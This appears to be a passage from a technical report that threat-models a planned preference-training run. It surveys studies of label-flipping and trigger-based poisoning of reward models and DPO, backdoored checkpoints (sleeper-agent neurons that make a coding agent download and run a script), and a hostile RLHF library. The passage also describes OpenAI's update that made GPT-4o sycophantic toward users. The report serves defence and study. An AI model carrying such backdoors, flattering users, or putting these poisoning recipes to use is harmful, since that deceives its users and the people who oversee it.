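An outsider can take over any of these positions, as with the hacked oil-futures website. Someone who steals the password to the vendor's upload account has the same access as the vendor but isn't deterred by the risk of losing a contract. The company should therefore record what each account can do, as well as how far it trusts the account's owner.

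### An insider at ByteDance

People writing a threat model can easily overlook employees because they are employees themselves. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported that ByteDance had confirmed dismissing an intern over alleged interference with its model training. ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company claims that the intern tampered with a research project in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with resource allocation, and says that its official projects were unaffected.

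The more detailed accusations are less well sourced. Insurance Journal (2024) relays a Chinese newspaper's account of an internal memo that alleged code manipulation and unauthorised modifications. People Matters, a human-resources news site, lists random delays inserted into training, reversed training steps, changes to colleagues' model weights and a backdoor in saved checkpoints. It adds that the intern allegedly attended troubleshooting meetings and used what came up there to refine the sabotage.

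ByteDance has confirmed that it dismissed the intern, but the sabotage remains the company's allegation. The intern denied wrongdoing during ByteDance's investigation, and these reports predate any court ruling. The size of the loss is also disputed. Rogelberg's headline put the damage at $10 million, while Firstpost reports that ByteDance called claims of losses in the millions "seriously exaggerated".

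Even as an allegation, the case is useful for planning. The supposed motive was an ordinary workplace grievance, and the supposed methods required only a team member's access. Random delays and stopped jobs also look like the faults that any large training run produces. The seven-part template would miss the part about the meetings, because its "adaptive" adversary learns from the model's outputs, whereas this one would have learned from the people investigating. The planned run's team could limit who attends an investigation once it suspects tampering, and give each person write access only to their own checkpoints.

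### Collusion between a training-time and a later adversary

The adversaries described so far act alone, but an annotator could also help plant a backdoor and tell a customer the trigger. Duddu and colleagues call such explicit coordination "collusion".

Poisoning can also help someone learn about the training data. Poisoned records can make a model memorise unusual examples, or widen the difference between its responses to records it has trained on and to records it has never seen. An adversary who can only query the model may later use that difference to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, an attack known as membership inference. In the planned run, the records at risk would include users' conversations.

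Duddu and colleagues predict whether two attacks will combine by looking for a property of the data or model that the first attack changes and the second depends on. If the first attack changes that property in the direction the second needs, the two adversaries have a reason to cooperate. The researchers describe this method as a heuristic based on correlations, and it accounts for the collusions they collected from 28 earlier papers on adversaries during training and afterwards.

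They also tested five new combinations, but only one involved a training-time adversary. In that one, one adversary poisoned an image classifier and another copied it by training a second model on its outputs. The method predicted that the two attacks would interfere with each other, because poisoning adds rare examples that a copy learns badly.

The experiment used CIFAR-100, a public set of small photographs in 100 classes. With no poisoning and 25,000 queries, the copied model classified 56.09% of clean test images correctly. This fell to 34.80% at the lowest poisoning rate, as predicted. On this evidence, someone trying to steal a model has no reason to recruit someone else to carry out poisoning.

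But the original model's accuracy fell too, from 62.24% to 33.69%. The copy was about as accurate as the poisoned original, so the result may show little more than that a damaged model yields a damaged copy. A poisoner who wanted to stay hidden would avoid such a large drop. The poisoning rate is also unclear, because the paper's text gives the lowest rate as 0.05% and its results table gives it as 5%.

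In the other four combinations, both attacks targeted models that had already been trained, and the results broadly matched predictions. For example, inferring the make-up of a model's training data was easier after copying the model. All five experiments used image classifiers, so their results are weak evidence about a reward model trained on comparisons.

Duddu and colleagues point out that an adversary with enough access doesn't need a partner, and this also applies to the planned run. If the company publishes its finished weights, nobody has to copy the model before attacking it. An annotator who also has a product account can use a backdoor without a customer's help.

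### Grading adversaries by resources

A person in the same role can be far more dangerous when a well-funded organisation backs them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, grades adversaries by "operational capacity". The levels run from opportunistic criminals after money to nation-state operations with very large resources, according to a summary page of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

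RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimates how feasible each would be for different categories of attacker. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with preliminary benchmarks. A developer can start from the adversary it wants to withstand and work out what protection it needs.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since applied the approach to trade secrets about how to build models. It pairs five levels of adversary capacity with five levels of security, each of which includes the ones below it. These secrets are harder to contain than weights because a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. The planned run's annotator instructions are also hard to contain, since 200 people outside the company have to read them. RAND calls the framework conditional because it describes what protection against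 a given adversary would probably take, and leaves the developer to decide which adversary to protect against.

SL5 is the highest level on the 2024 scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines it as security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. It describes these institutions as having state-level infrastructure, and expertise years ahead of anything public.

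The SL5 standard comes from a task force of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says SL5 must cover physical security, insiders and suppliers as well as computer networks. SL5 remains a goal. Speaking as the group's co-lead in the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described its mission as giving American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years.

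A company that post-trains an 8-billion-parameter model does not need SL5, one of the security levels RAND set out in 2024 for protecting weights from theft and misuse. The model's starting weights are public, so a thief would gain only what the company's training had added. The company also has more to fear from tampering than from theft.

An adversary's resources also matter less when people are given access as part of their work. An annotator needs no hacking skill to falsify labels. Three annotators supply 750 comparisons, or 1.25% of the total, so an adversary who couldn't break into any system might influence that share by bribing three people. The team should therefore record the access each threat requires and the least capable adversary who could obtain it, whether through skill, money or applying for the job.

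### Declaring adversaries out of scope

No design withstands every adversary, so every threat model excludes some. If the excluded adversaries aren't listed, a reviewer can't tell whether they were left out deliberately, and customers may assume the design protects against them.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a detailed public example in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Under its ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), the company aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

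The standard excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop attacks using unknown software flaws. Anthropic excludes them because further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

A footnote narrows "internal employees". Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic" insiders but excludes "sophisticated" ones, and it defines the two by access instead of skill. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. Under this definition, an intern who could alter colleagues' weights, as ByteDance alleges, would count as sophisticated.

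Version 2.2 widened the exclusion. Anthropic's log of changes records that the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

One objection is that Anthropic excluded insiders and states because they are hard to stop, not because they matter less. The stated reason makes some sense for a state that already has its own weapons experts. It makes less sense for an employee, because the harm depends on who ends up with the weights. An employee could steal them and then sell or publish them, which could put them in the hands of the criminal and terrorist groups that the standard does cover.

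In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic says that some later safeguards, such as high robustness against misuse by state-level actors, would probably be difficult or impossible for it to achieve alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, keeps the ASL-3 protections among the company's own plans. For more capable models, it recommends that the whole industry aim for security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 and guard against malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally, but it does plan to log all critical development work and search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders.

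The objection therefore has some merit, but it doesn't count against declaring exclusions, because critics could raise it only after Anthropic had published its list.

Even a public list can cause disputes if its boundaries are vague. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a LessWrong post, a critic rejects the argument that the exclusions answer the post's concerns. Part of the dispute was whether people who work for Anthropic's computing suppliers count as outsiders, whom the standard covers, or as insiders with access to the weights, whom it may not cover. The planned run has the same ambiguity about its cluster operator, which the company can settle by naming the operator's administrators in one list or the other.

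The company could not sensibly copy Anthropic's insider exclusion, because that would leave most of its own training team out of the threat model. It might instead use two narrower exclusions like these.

| Out of scope | Reason | Still in scope | Reconsider when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state agency that targets this run in particular | The run offers such an agency little that it couldn't build from public models | Untargeted attacks on the library or the cluster operator, whoever is behind them | The company sells the model to a government or a defence supplier |
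| Two administrators acting together | The team is too small to have a third person check everything they do | Any one employee acting alone | The team hires another administrator |

The company excludes the state agency because it expects little interest from one, though new facts about its customers could prove it wrong. It excludes the pair of administrators because it lacks the resources to stop them, and they might still try. That leaves a residual risk, one that remains after every mitigation the company has chosen, and a named person other than the two administrators should accept it in writing.

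## Threats through preference data, user feedback and the reward model

An annotator who flips preference labels affects the policy indirectly. The false labels change the reward model's loss and therefore its scores, which change what the policy learns to write. The effect can weaken along the way, so enough false labels to ruin the reward model may still leave the policy almost unharmed.

### From a flipped label to a changed policy

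For each comparison, training raises the score of the answer labelled as better relative to the other, with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. In the earlier example, where the model gives answer a an 82% chance of winning, an honest label for a widens the gap with strength 0.18, and a flipped label narrows it with strength 0.82. Flipping the label therefore changes the push by 0.18 + 0.82 = 1, and this change is the same whatever the scores are.

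*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) reports a similar result for simplified policies trained directly on comparisons. For these policies, flipping one comparison shifts the training signal by a fixed amount, regardless of the policy's current state. Anyone who can see the answers can therefore calculate before training how much each flip would shift the signal.

Adding a false comparison shifts the reward model less than flipping a true one. If refusal beats risky advice in 80 of 100 comparisons, flipping ten of those 80 makes the count 70 to 30, while adding ten false comparisons makes it 80 to 30. The gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses settles near the natural logarithm of that ratio, so it falls from 1.39 to 0.85 with the flips and to 0.98 with the additions.

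The next step is from scores to behaviour. The RLHF objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Ideal training would thus multiply the reference model's odds between two answers by e^(gap/β). Reversing the order of two scores matters far more than narrowing the gap between them. With β at 0.1 and a gap of 1.39, the odds of refusing rise about a millionfold. In the earlier example, one dishonest annotator's evenly spread labels cut the gap to 1.37, which lowers those odds by about a fifth, a change no user would notice. Concentrating the labels on one subject made the gap −0.13, so the odds of risky advice end up nearly four times the reference model's.

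Real training stops well short of this solution, which is one reason an effect can fade. The policy learns only from answers it writes. If it gives risky advice once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 800 answers will probably contain no example for the reward model to favour. Similarly, the policy can learn a backdoor only if the trigger appears during reinforcement learning. A poisoned reward model may also favour the harmful answer only about half the time, and the policy can't learn much from such scores.

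### What the adversary wants

An adversary who only wants to make the model worse can flip preference labels at random, but this is a weak attack. Suppose honest annotators prefer refusing 80% of the time and the adversary flips a random 5% of all labels. The share of labels that favor refusing falls to 77%, and the gap between the reward scores for refusing and complying falls from 1.39 to 1.21. The scores stay in the right order until the flips approach half of the data.

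Topic steering concentrates the flips on one subject, where they can outweigh the honest labels while overall accuracy hardly moves.

In a backdoor attack, the adversary puts an unusual trigger word into some prompts and prefers the harmful answer whenever the word appears. Honest annotators never label such prompts, so no honest labels contradict the false ones, and tests without the trigger look normal. However, the adversary must be able to write or change prompts, which annotators in the planned run cannot do.

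### Experiments on human feedback

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who both wrote prompts and labelled answers. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 of Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons. In some of these comparisons, they added the word "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

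Poisoning just 0.5% of the records (212) reduced the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the trigger from 73% to 42.5%. Poisoning 5% reduced it to 28%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74% throughout, so a standard test would not have detected the problem.

The policy was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. A backdoor that worked on any subject appeared only when they poisoned 5% of the records, or about 2,100. Poisoning 3% produced a backdoor when every poisoned prompt concerned murder, but it worked poorly on other subjects.

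The reward model's accuracy may explain why 0.5% was too little. At that level it was 42.5%, close to a coin toss, so the policy received inconsistent scores, whereas at 5% the reward model preferred the harmful answer about 72% of the time. Another explanation, from Rando and Tramèr, is that RLHF may resist deliberate errors because it already copes with a lot of honest disagreement between annotators.

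RankPoison, an attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, targeted the length of answers. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it makes a model's output much longer when the trigger appears. Longer answers cost more money to generate, and a team that looks only for unsafe answers would miss the attack.

Both of those attacks rely on triggers. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic adversary is an annotator who can change only the label. Wu, Wang and colleagues had tested this case in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024), with an adversary who flips labels to promote or demote one chosen answer. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a public dataset of 30,000 safety comparisons, the attack reached a 100% success rate against the reward model by flipping 0.3% of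 the labels, or about 90.

Much of the effect remained after reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues picked a target answer at random, which the clean policy chose less than 1% of the time. After they flipped 1% of the labels, the policy chose it 93% of the time. With 5% flipped, that rose to 99%.

These figures need some care because the language-model experiment was a single run, and its adversary could see the whole dataset and pick the most useful labels to flip. The dataset also repeats many of its answers, so flips involving the same answer reinforce each other. Success varied a lot between tasks. When the reward model scored play in Atari games, the best promotion attack succeeded only about half the time with 5% of the labels flipped.

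The 1% in this experiment is consistent with Rando and Tramèr's 5%, because making a policy favour one fixed answer is much easier than making it harmful on every subject.

### Direct preference optimisation and graders

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the shortcut that needs no reward model, uses this loss for one comparison:

−log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

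The direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss is the reward model's loss with each score replaced by β times a log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under the reference model. A flipped label therefore affects the policy's training directly. The policy doesn't have to generate a harmful answer first, because the dataset already contains one.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, tested a SUDO-type backdoor on three models of about 7 billion parameters each, using the same Anthropic comparisons. They report that the attack needs only 0.5% poisoned data under DPO, compared with at least 4% under PPO. They took the PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr and did not run PPO themselves.

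The result also depends on which records the adversary poisons. On Llama 2, with GPT-4 rating harmfulness from 1 to 5, carefully chosen records gave a score of 3.42 at 0.5% poisoning after five passes through the data. Randomly chosen records gave 2.26 at 0.5% and needed 4% to reach 3.43. With random poisoning, DPO looks about as resistant as PPO. Careful selection made attacks on DPO much more effective, but Rando and Tramèr found that choosing the most harmful conversations gave little advantage against their reward model.

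Few adversaries could identify the most influential records. To find them, Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on the whole clean dataset. The most influential records for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models. An annotator who sees 250 pairs couldn't identify these records, but an employee who can read the comparison store could.

Without a trigger, the attack became impractical. To achieve the same effect, the adversary had to poison about 25% of the data when selecting the records, or 50% when choosing them at random. A lower β made poisoning easier in these experiments, so mistyping β too low would also make the run more vulnerable to poisoning.

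When a grader replaces preference data in part of the training, attackers can poison the tasks instead. In April 2026, Guo and colleagues planted backdoors by adding 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000, about 2% of the data, without altering the grader. On coding tasks, the trigger made an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model comply with harmful requests 76% of the time, compared with 11% for a model trained only on clean tasks. Without the trigger, the backdoored model behaved almost the same as the clean one, and its coding scores were also nearly the same.

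In a comparison of three attack routes, supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples for a similar effect, and RLHF was the hardest to poison. The attack on graded tasks uses long instructions as triggers, which a person reading the tasks might notice.

The source of the 2,000 coding tasks determines who can poison them, but the planned run's design document doesn't record it. If staff write the tasks, only an insider can poison them. If the company downloads them, whoever published them could also have poisoned them and belongs on the data-flow diagram.

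### Share or absolute number

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged the practice, followed in most poisoning papers, of reporting the amount of poison as a percentage. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger, and 100 were not, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

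When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples also largely determined whether the attack succeeded, and the amount of clean data had little effect. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern for graded tasks.

Neither group varied the amount of clean preference data. The best evidence on whether the share or the number of poisoned records matters more comes from Rando and Tramèr, who concluded that the share does. Two PPO passes over data with 3% poisoning exposed the policy to about 2,550 poisoned prompts but produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, which exposed it to about 2,130. This evidence is weak because repeating a prompt may have less effect than adding a new one, and because Rando and Tramèr never held the number of poisoned records fixed while changing the size of the dataset.

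The Bradley-Terry arithmetic suggests that both could be right, depending on the adversary's goal. To change the model's responses on a subject that honest annotators also label, the false labels have to outweigh the honest ones, so their share of that subject's labels matters. With a rare trigger, there are no honest labels to outweigh, and the reward model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern. Share may still matter in the reinforcement-learning stage, because a smaller share of triggered prompts gives the policy fewer chances to find the rewarded behaviour. Until someone runs the missing experiment, a threat model should include both the number and the share of poisoned examples.

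### What each adversary in the planned run could reach

If each annotator supplies 250 comparisons, one annotator accounts for 0.42% of the data and twelve account for 5%. The table uses published results to calculate the equivalent number of records in the planned run, first assuming the same share of the data and then the same absolute number of records. It also shows how many annotators would be needed to supply those records.

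| Published effect | If the share matters | If the number matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model promotes one chosen answer (Wu and colleagues) | 0.3%: 180 records, 1 annotator | About 90 records, 1 annotator |
| Trigger breaks the reward model's safety ranking (Rando and Tramèr) | 0.5%: 300 records, 2 annotators | 212 records, 1 annotator |
| Trigger makes a DPO policy harmful, using selected records (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 0.5%: 300 records, 2 annotators | About 212 records, 1 annotator |
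| Trigger makes a PPO policy harmful on one topic (Rando and Tramèr) | 3%: 1,800 records, 8 annotators | About 1,280 records, 6 annotators |
| Trigger makes a PPO policy harmful on any topic (Rando and Tramèr) | 5%: 3,000 records, 12 annotators | About 2,130 records, 9 annotators |
| DPO policy becomes harmful without a trigger, using selected records (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 25%: 15,000 records, 60 annotators | About 10,600 records, 43 annotators |

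The table overstates what annotators can do. Four of its six rows need a trigger in the prompt, and the company chooses the prompts these annotators receive. They could try to use a rare word that some prompts already contain, but the company would have to assign them enough of those prompts. The first row needs no trigger, and a single annotator has enough labels for it, but Wu and colleagues' adversary chose the best flips from the entire dataset, while an annotator can flip only the pairs they are given.

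The vendor has neither problem, because it controls five-sixths of the data and could alter the prompts in the files it returns if the company doesn't check them. It could therefore produce every effect in the table.

There are other reasons to doubt that these results will transfer. The preference experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, and Rando and Tramèr used comparisons containing answers from someone else's model. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the same prompts were used for both the reward model and PPO. The planned model is of similar size, which is mildly reassuring, but its data will be different, and in Wu and colleagues' results, changing the data made more difference than changing the attack. The published percentages are useful for ranking threats, but not for setting a safe limit.

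### Product users, and harm without an adversary

Product users write their own prompts, so they can include a trigger. Rando and Tramèr warn that curating preference data may become harder if developers automatically train on feedback from millions of untrusted chat users, but they did not test an attack through such feedback. In the planned run, 300 records would be 3% of the users' 10,000 choices, and 3,000 would be 30%. One person could submit many of these records through fake accounts, and Wu and colleagues note that malware could submit choices from other people's devices.

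Users, however, can't choose a harmful answer if the product's current model refuses both times. The simulated annotator usually had a harmful answer to prefer, because Rando and Tramèr's records contained answers from a model without safety training.

Feedback from honest users can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing poor ideas. OpenAI explained in early May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off,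 but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

No adversary was involved, and the users' ratings were presumably sincere. The same thing could happen in the planned run on a smaller scale. Suppose annotators prefer a frank answer to a flattering one 70% of the time, while users do so only 40% of the time. If users supply three-quarters of the labels in a group of comparisons, the frank answer wins only 47.5% of them, and the reward model learns to score flattery higher. Fraud checks would not catch this, because every label is honest. The company therefore needs to compare the annotators' labels with the users' before merging them, and to test the policy for flattery before release.

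### Mitigations and their limits

The easiest control is to accept less data from the vendor. If the vendor's file contains only a comparison number, a choice and an annotator identifier, and the company joins these to its own copies of the prompts and answers, nobody at the vendor can insert a trigger into the training data. Pathmanathan and colleagues also stress the integrity of prompts, because attacks without triggers needed much more data. Accepting less data doesn't prevent flipped labels or protect text that users write.

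The company can also keep users' prompts out of reinforcement learning and use them only to train the reward model. Rando and Tramèr's attack depended on the same prompts appearing in both stages. Nobody in these studies measured how much this separation helps. It would also give the policy less practice on the questions users ask.

**Caps per annotator.** Wu and colleagues cite a safety dataset in which 70 people labelled about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs, so four dishonest annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. They recommend using many annotators and giving each a small share. In the planned run, four annotators would control 1.7%. These figures are calculated, not tested by experiment, and one person could get around a cap by using several accounts. The company would need a similar cap for product users. If each account were limited to ten choices, an attacker would need 300 accounts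 to supply 3,000 records, which a determined adversary could manage, but not without visible activity.

**Overlapping labels.** Wu and colleagues also propose collecting several labels for each pair and taking the majority, but did not test it. Suppose twelve of the 200 annotators are dishonest and the company assigns three people to each pair at random. Dishonest annotators would form a majority on about 1% of the vendor's pairs, whereas with single labels they would decide 6%. The 1% understates their influence, because a single dishonest annotator also decides the label whenever the two honest ones disagree. If honest annotators pick the better answer 80% of the time, two of them will disagree on 32% of pairs. Overlap also leaves far fewer distinct pairs, so the company might reserve it for sensitive subjects.

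**Hidden check items.** Gold comparisons work well against carelessness, because someone who clicks at random will get about half of them wrong. They work less well against topic steering, where an annotator lies only on one subject. If that subject makes up a tenth of the work and the annotator's 250 pairs include ten gold comparisons, there is about a 35% chance that none of the ten falls in that subject. A single wrong answer could also be an honest disagreement. The company can make detection more likely by placing more gold comparisons on the subjects where steering would do most harm. Gold comparisons also have to be clear-cut to be fair, so they are little help with close calls, where a dishonest label is easiest to defend.

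**Outlier filtering** has been measured the most, and most of the results are discouraging. Wu and colleagues tried three defences in their language-model experiment: removing records with unusual internal representations, removing those with the highest loss, and ALIBI, which adds random noise to labels. None made much difference, even with only 0.3% of labels flipped. ALIBI did better on product recommendations, where it cut the attack's success rate at promoting a chosen item from 100% to about 60% with 10% of labels flipped.

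Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the 10% of records with the highest loss and missed most of the poisoned ones. A plausible reason is that a backdoor is a simple, consistent pattern that the model soon learns, while honest but unusual opinions keep a high loss. Removing the lowest-loss records caught about 60% of the poisoned records when the attacker had selected them carefully, but failed when they were chosen at random. The defences that Guo and colleagues tried against backdoors from graded tasks reduced the attack's success by only about 10% on average.

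*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposes a method that aims to limit the damage from false labels without identifying them. It relies on each flip having a fixed, calculable effect. The method assumes an upper limit, K, on the number of flips and removes the K comparisons where a flip would do the most damage, or, in a softer version, gives them less weight. Yang and colleagues prove limits on how far any K flips can then move the policy, but the proofs cover a simplified class of policies, and their tests on more realistic ones are small and preliminary. To guard against twelve dishonest annotators, the company would have to set K at 3,000 and discard that many comparisons, most of them probably honest. The discarded pairs would also be ones whose two answers differ strongly, which are often worth having. The method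 was designed for DPO, so the company would need to adapt it before using it on a reward model.

**A separate reward model for auditing** gives a second score for the policy's answers. Rando and Tramèr used a reward model trained on clean data to measure how harmful their poisoned policies had become. Pathmanathan and colleagues did the same and found that its scores were consistent with GPT-4's ratings. The planned run could include one audit model trained on comparisons labelled by staff, another trained only on the vendor's data, and a third trained only on the users' data. If the models' scores conflict on a subject, someone should read the comparisons on that subject. If the training reward keeps rising during reinforcement learning while the audit score falls, the cause may be poisoning or reward hacking.

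The researchers knew that their audit data was clean and what the trigger was, but the company won't. Their poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary prompts, so an audit that never includes the trigger will find no disagreement. An auditor can still catch flattery or a change of view on one subject if the test prompts cover it. However, there will be few staff labels, and a reward model trained on a few hundred comparisons makes many mistakes of its own.

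## Threats through software, base models and computing infrastructure

The company stops checking labels once a comparison enters its store. During training, a library that the company didn't write reads the comparisons, groups them into batches and calculates the loss. Anyone who controls that library, a package it depends on, or the machine that runs it can flip labels without bribing an annotator.

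The table lists the third-party and rented components of the planned run. "Ordinary evaluation" here means checking accuracy on held-out comparisons, coding scores and responses to a standard set of safety prompts.

| Component | What a compromise could change | Would ordinary evaluation show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training library | Labels, rewards or weight updates, on every subject or only one | Only a crude change |
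| Other packages | Anything the job can read or write, including its credentials | Not theft, which leaves the model unchanged |
| Base model | Behaviour that waits for a trigger | Only if a test prompt contains the trigger |
| Downloaded datasets | What the policy practises, including the coding tasks | Poor quality, yes; a backdoor, no |
| Container image | Any software packed inside it | Depends on which software changed |
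| Cluster scheduler (assigns jobs to machines) | Which code runs, and with which keys | Failed jobs, yes; an extra job that copies data, no |
| Checkpoint store | The policy, during the run or after the final test | Not if the change comes after the test |

Evaluation misses most of these attacks because it samples typical behaviour, which a careful adversary leaves alone.

The scheduler starts the jobs it receives and gives them access to data and keys, but it is easy to neglect because it doesn't handle labels. If it accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it over the network, an intruder can get that access by submitting a job, without finding a flaw in the training code. The company should require a login to submit jobs and keep the scheduler off the public internet.

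### A training tool that flips labels on one subject

*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) simulates a hostile training tool. The attacker either publishes an RLHF tool or tampers with an existing open-source one, adding a classifier that detects comparisons on a chosen subject. When a user supplies comparisons, the tool swaps the preferred and rejected answers in some or all of those on that subject, then trains the reward model and the policy as usual. If the data contains nothing on the subject, the tool changes nothing, so most people who try it will find that it works correctly.

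In the experiment, the user wanted a model that produced less hate speech and the attacker wanted to prevent this. Entezami and Naseh trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age, with about 93% accuracy. They ran this classifier on 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, and it flagged a quarter of them as containing hate speech. They flipped the preference labels on between a quarter and all of the flagged comparisons, or about 6% to 25% of the 6,192, and measured how often the resulting reward models agreed with held-out labels.

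| Hate-speech comparisons flipped | DistilBERT reward model | GPT-2 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

The GPT-2 reward model lost less than one percentage point when half of the targeted labels were flipped. A company would have no clean run to compare with, so it would probably accept any figure in the right-hand column.

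Overall accuracy falls so little because most of the test concerns other subjects, and the damage would be even harder to see on a rarer subject. If a quarter of the test comparisons also involved hate speech and the DistilBERT model reversed its judgement on all of them, its accuracy would fall from 65.7% to about 57.9%. The measured accuracy of 59.08% is close to that, so the model may have learned nearly the opposite of what the user wanted on hate speech.

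The change in the reward model also affected the policy. Entezami and Naseh trained three sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 762 million parameters, with the clean and poisoned reward models, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. Policies trained on poisoned rewards generally scored lower, and flipping a quarter of the targeted labels was enough to shift the scores noticeably. The pattern varied between models, and the largest model's scores clustered near zero.

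These policy results are less convincing than the reward-model results. Entezami and Naseh plot scores rather than reporting the rate of hateful answers, and the judge was right only about two-thirds of the time. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers did little tuning. The experiment gives good evidence that a tool can redirect a reward model on one subject without an obvious fall in accuracy, but it doesn't show how an 8-billion-parameter policy would behave.

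Clean source data gives no protection because the tool swaps the answers after they leave the store, as a tampered loading script would. The tool could also defeat the company's other checks. If the same library measures held-out accuracy, it can flip those labels too, and the poisoned model will appear accurate. An audit reward model trained with the same library will have the same fault as the model it is supposed to check.

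The company therefore needs scoring code that doesn't depend on the training library. A short script could load the finished reward model and compare its scores with the stored labels, one subject at a time. If the scores contradict most of the labels on a subject, something probably reversed those labels during training. The script would be less useful against partial flipping. If annotators prefer refusal in 80% of comparisons and the library flips a quarter of them, refusal still wins 65%, and the reward model still scores it higher, but by a smaller margin.

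An open-source library is harder to corrupt unnoticed than a hosted service because outsiders can read its code. TRL had more than 8 million downloads by January 2025, according to Entezami and Naseh, so someone would probably question a hate-speech classifier in its code. But a package in a registry can differ from the code in its public repository, and few people read the code of every package their libraries install.

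### Base models and checkpoints with a backdoor

The planned run also depends on files that nobody can usefully read. In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, the business-software company ServiceNow points out that engineers can inspect code but often treat datasets and model weights as black boxes.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft post from 12 November, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints used in post-training can hijack coding agents and lead to remote code execution, where an attacker's code runs on someone else's machine. The planned run is exposed to both threats because it downloads its starting weights, may download its 2,000 coding tasks, and trains the policy to write programs that other software will execute.

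A small change to a checkpoint can be enough to plant a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a technique called Lazarus, which turns a capable agent into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons. The attacker looks for neurons that rarely activate and rewrites one so that it responds to a trigger and forces the model to output a particular token. Several such neurons in a chain can produce a whole command. According to the Russian-language report *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), about 50 examples were enough to train a simple classifier to tell inputs with the trigger from ordinary ones.

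TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a test on a model with 8 billion parameters, the same size as the planned model. The model behaved normally for three turns while repairing a web server. The server then returned a "connection refused" error, which triggered the model to issue a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

The attack requires permission to change the weights but no retraining, and it may not require much expertise. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.5 model, discovered most of the technique on its own. Microsoft has not seen anyone use it in a real attack.

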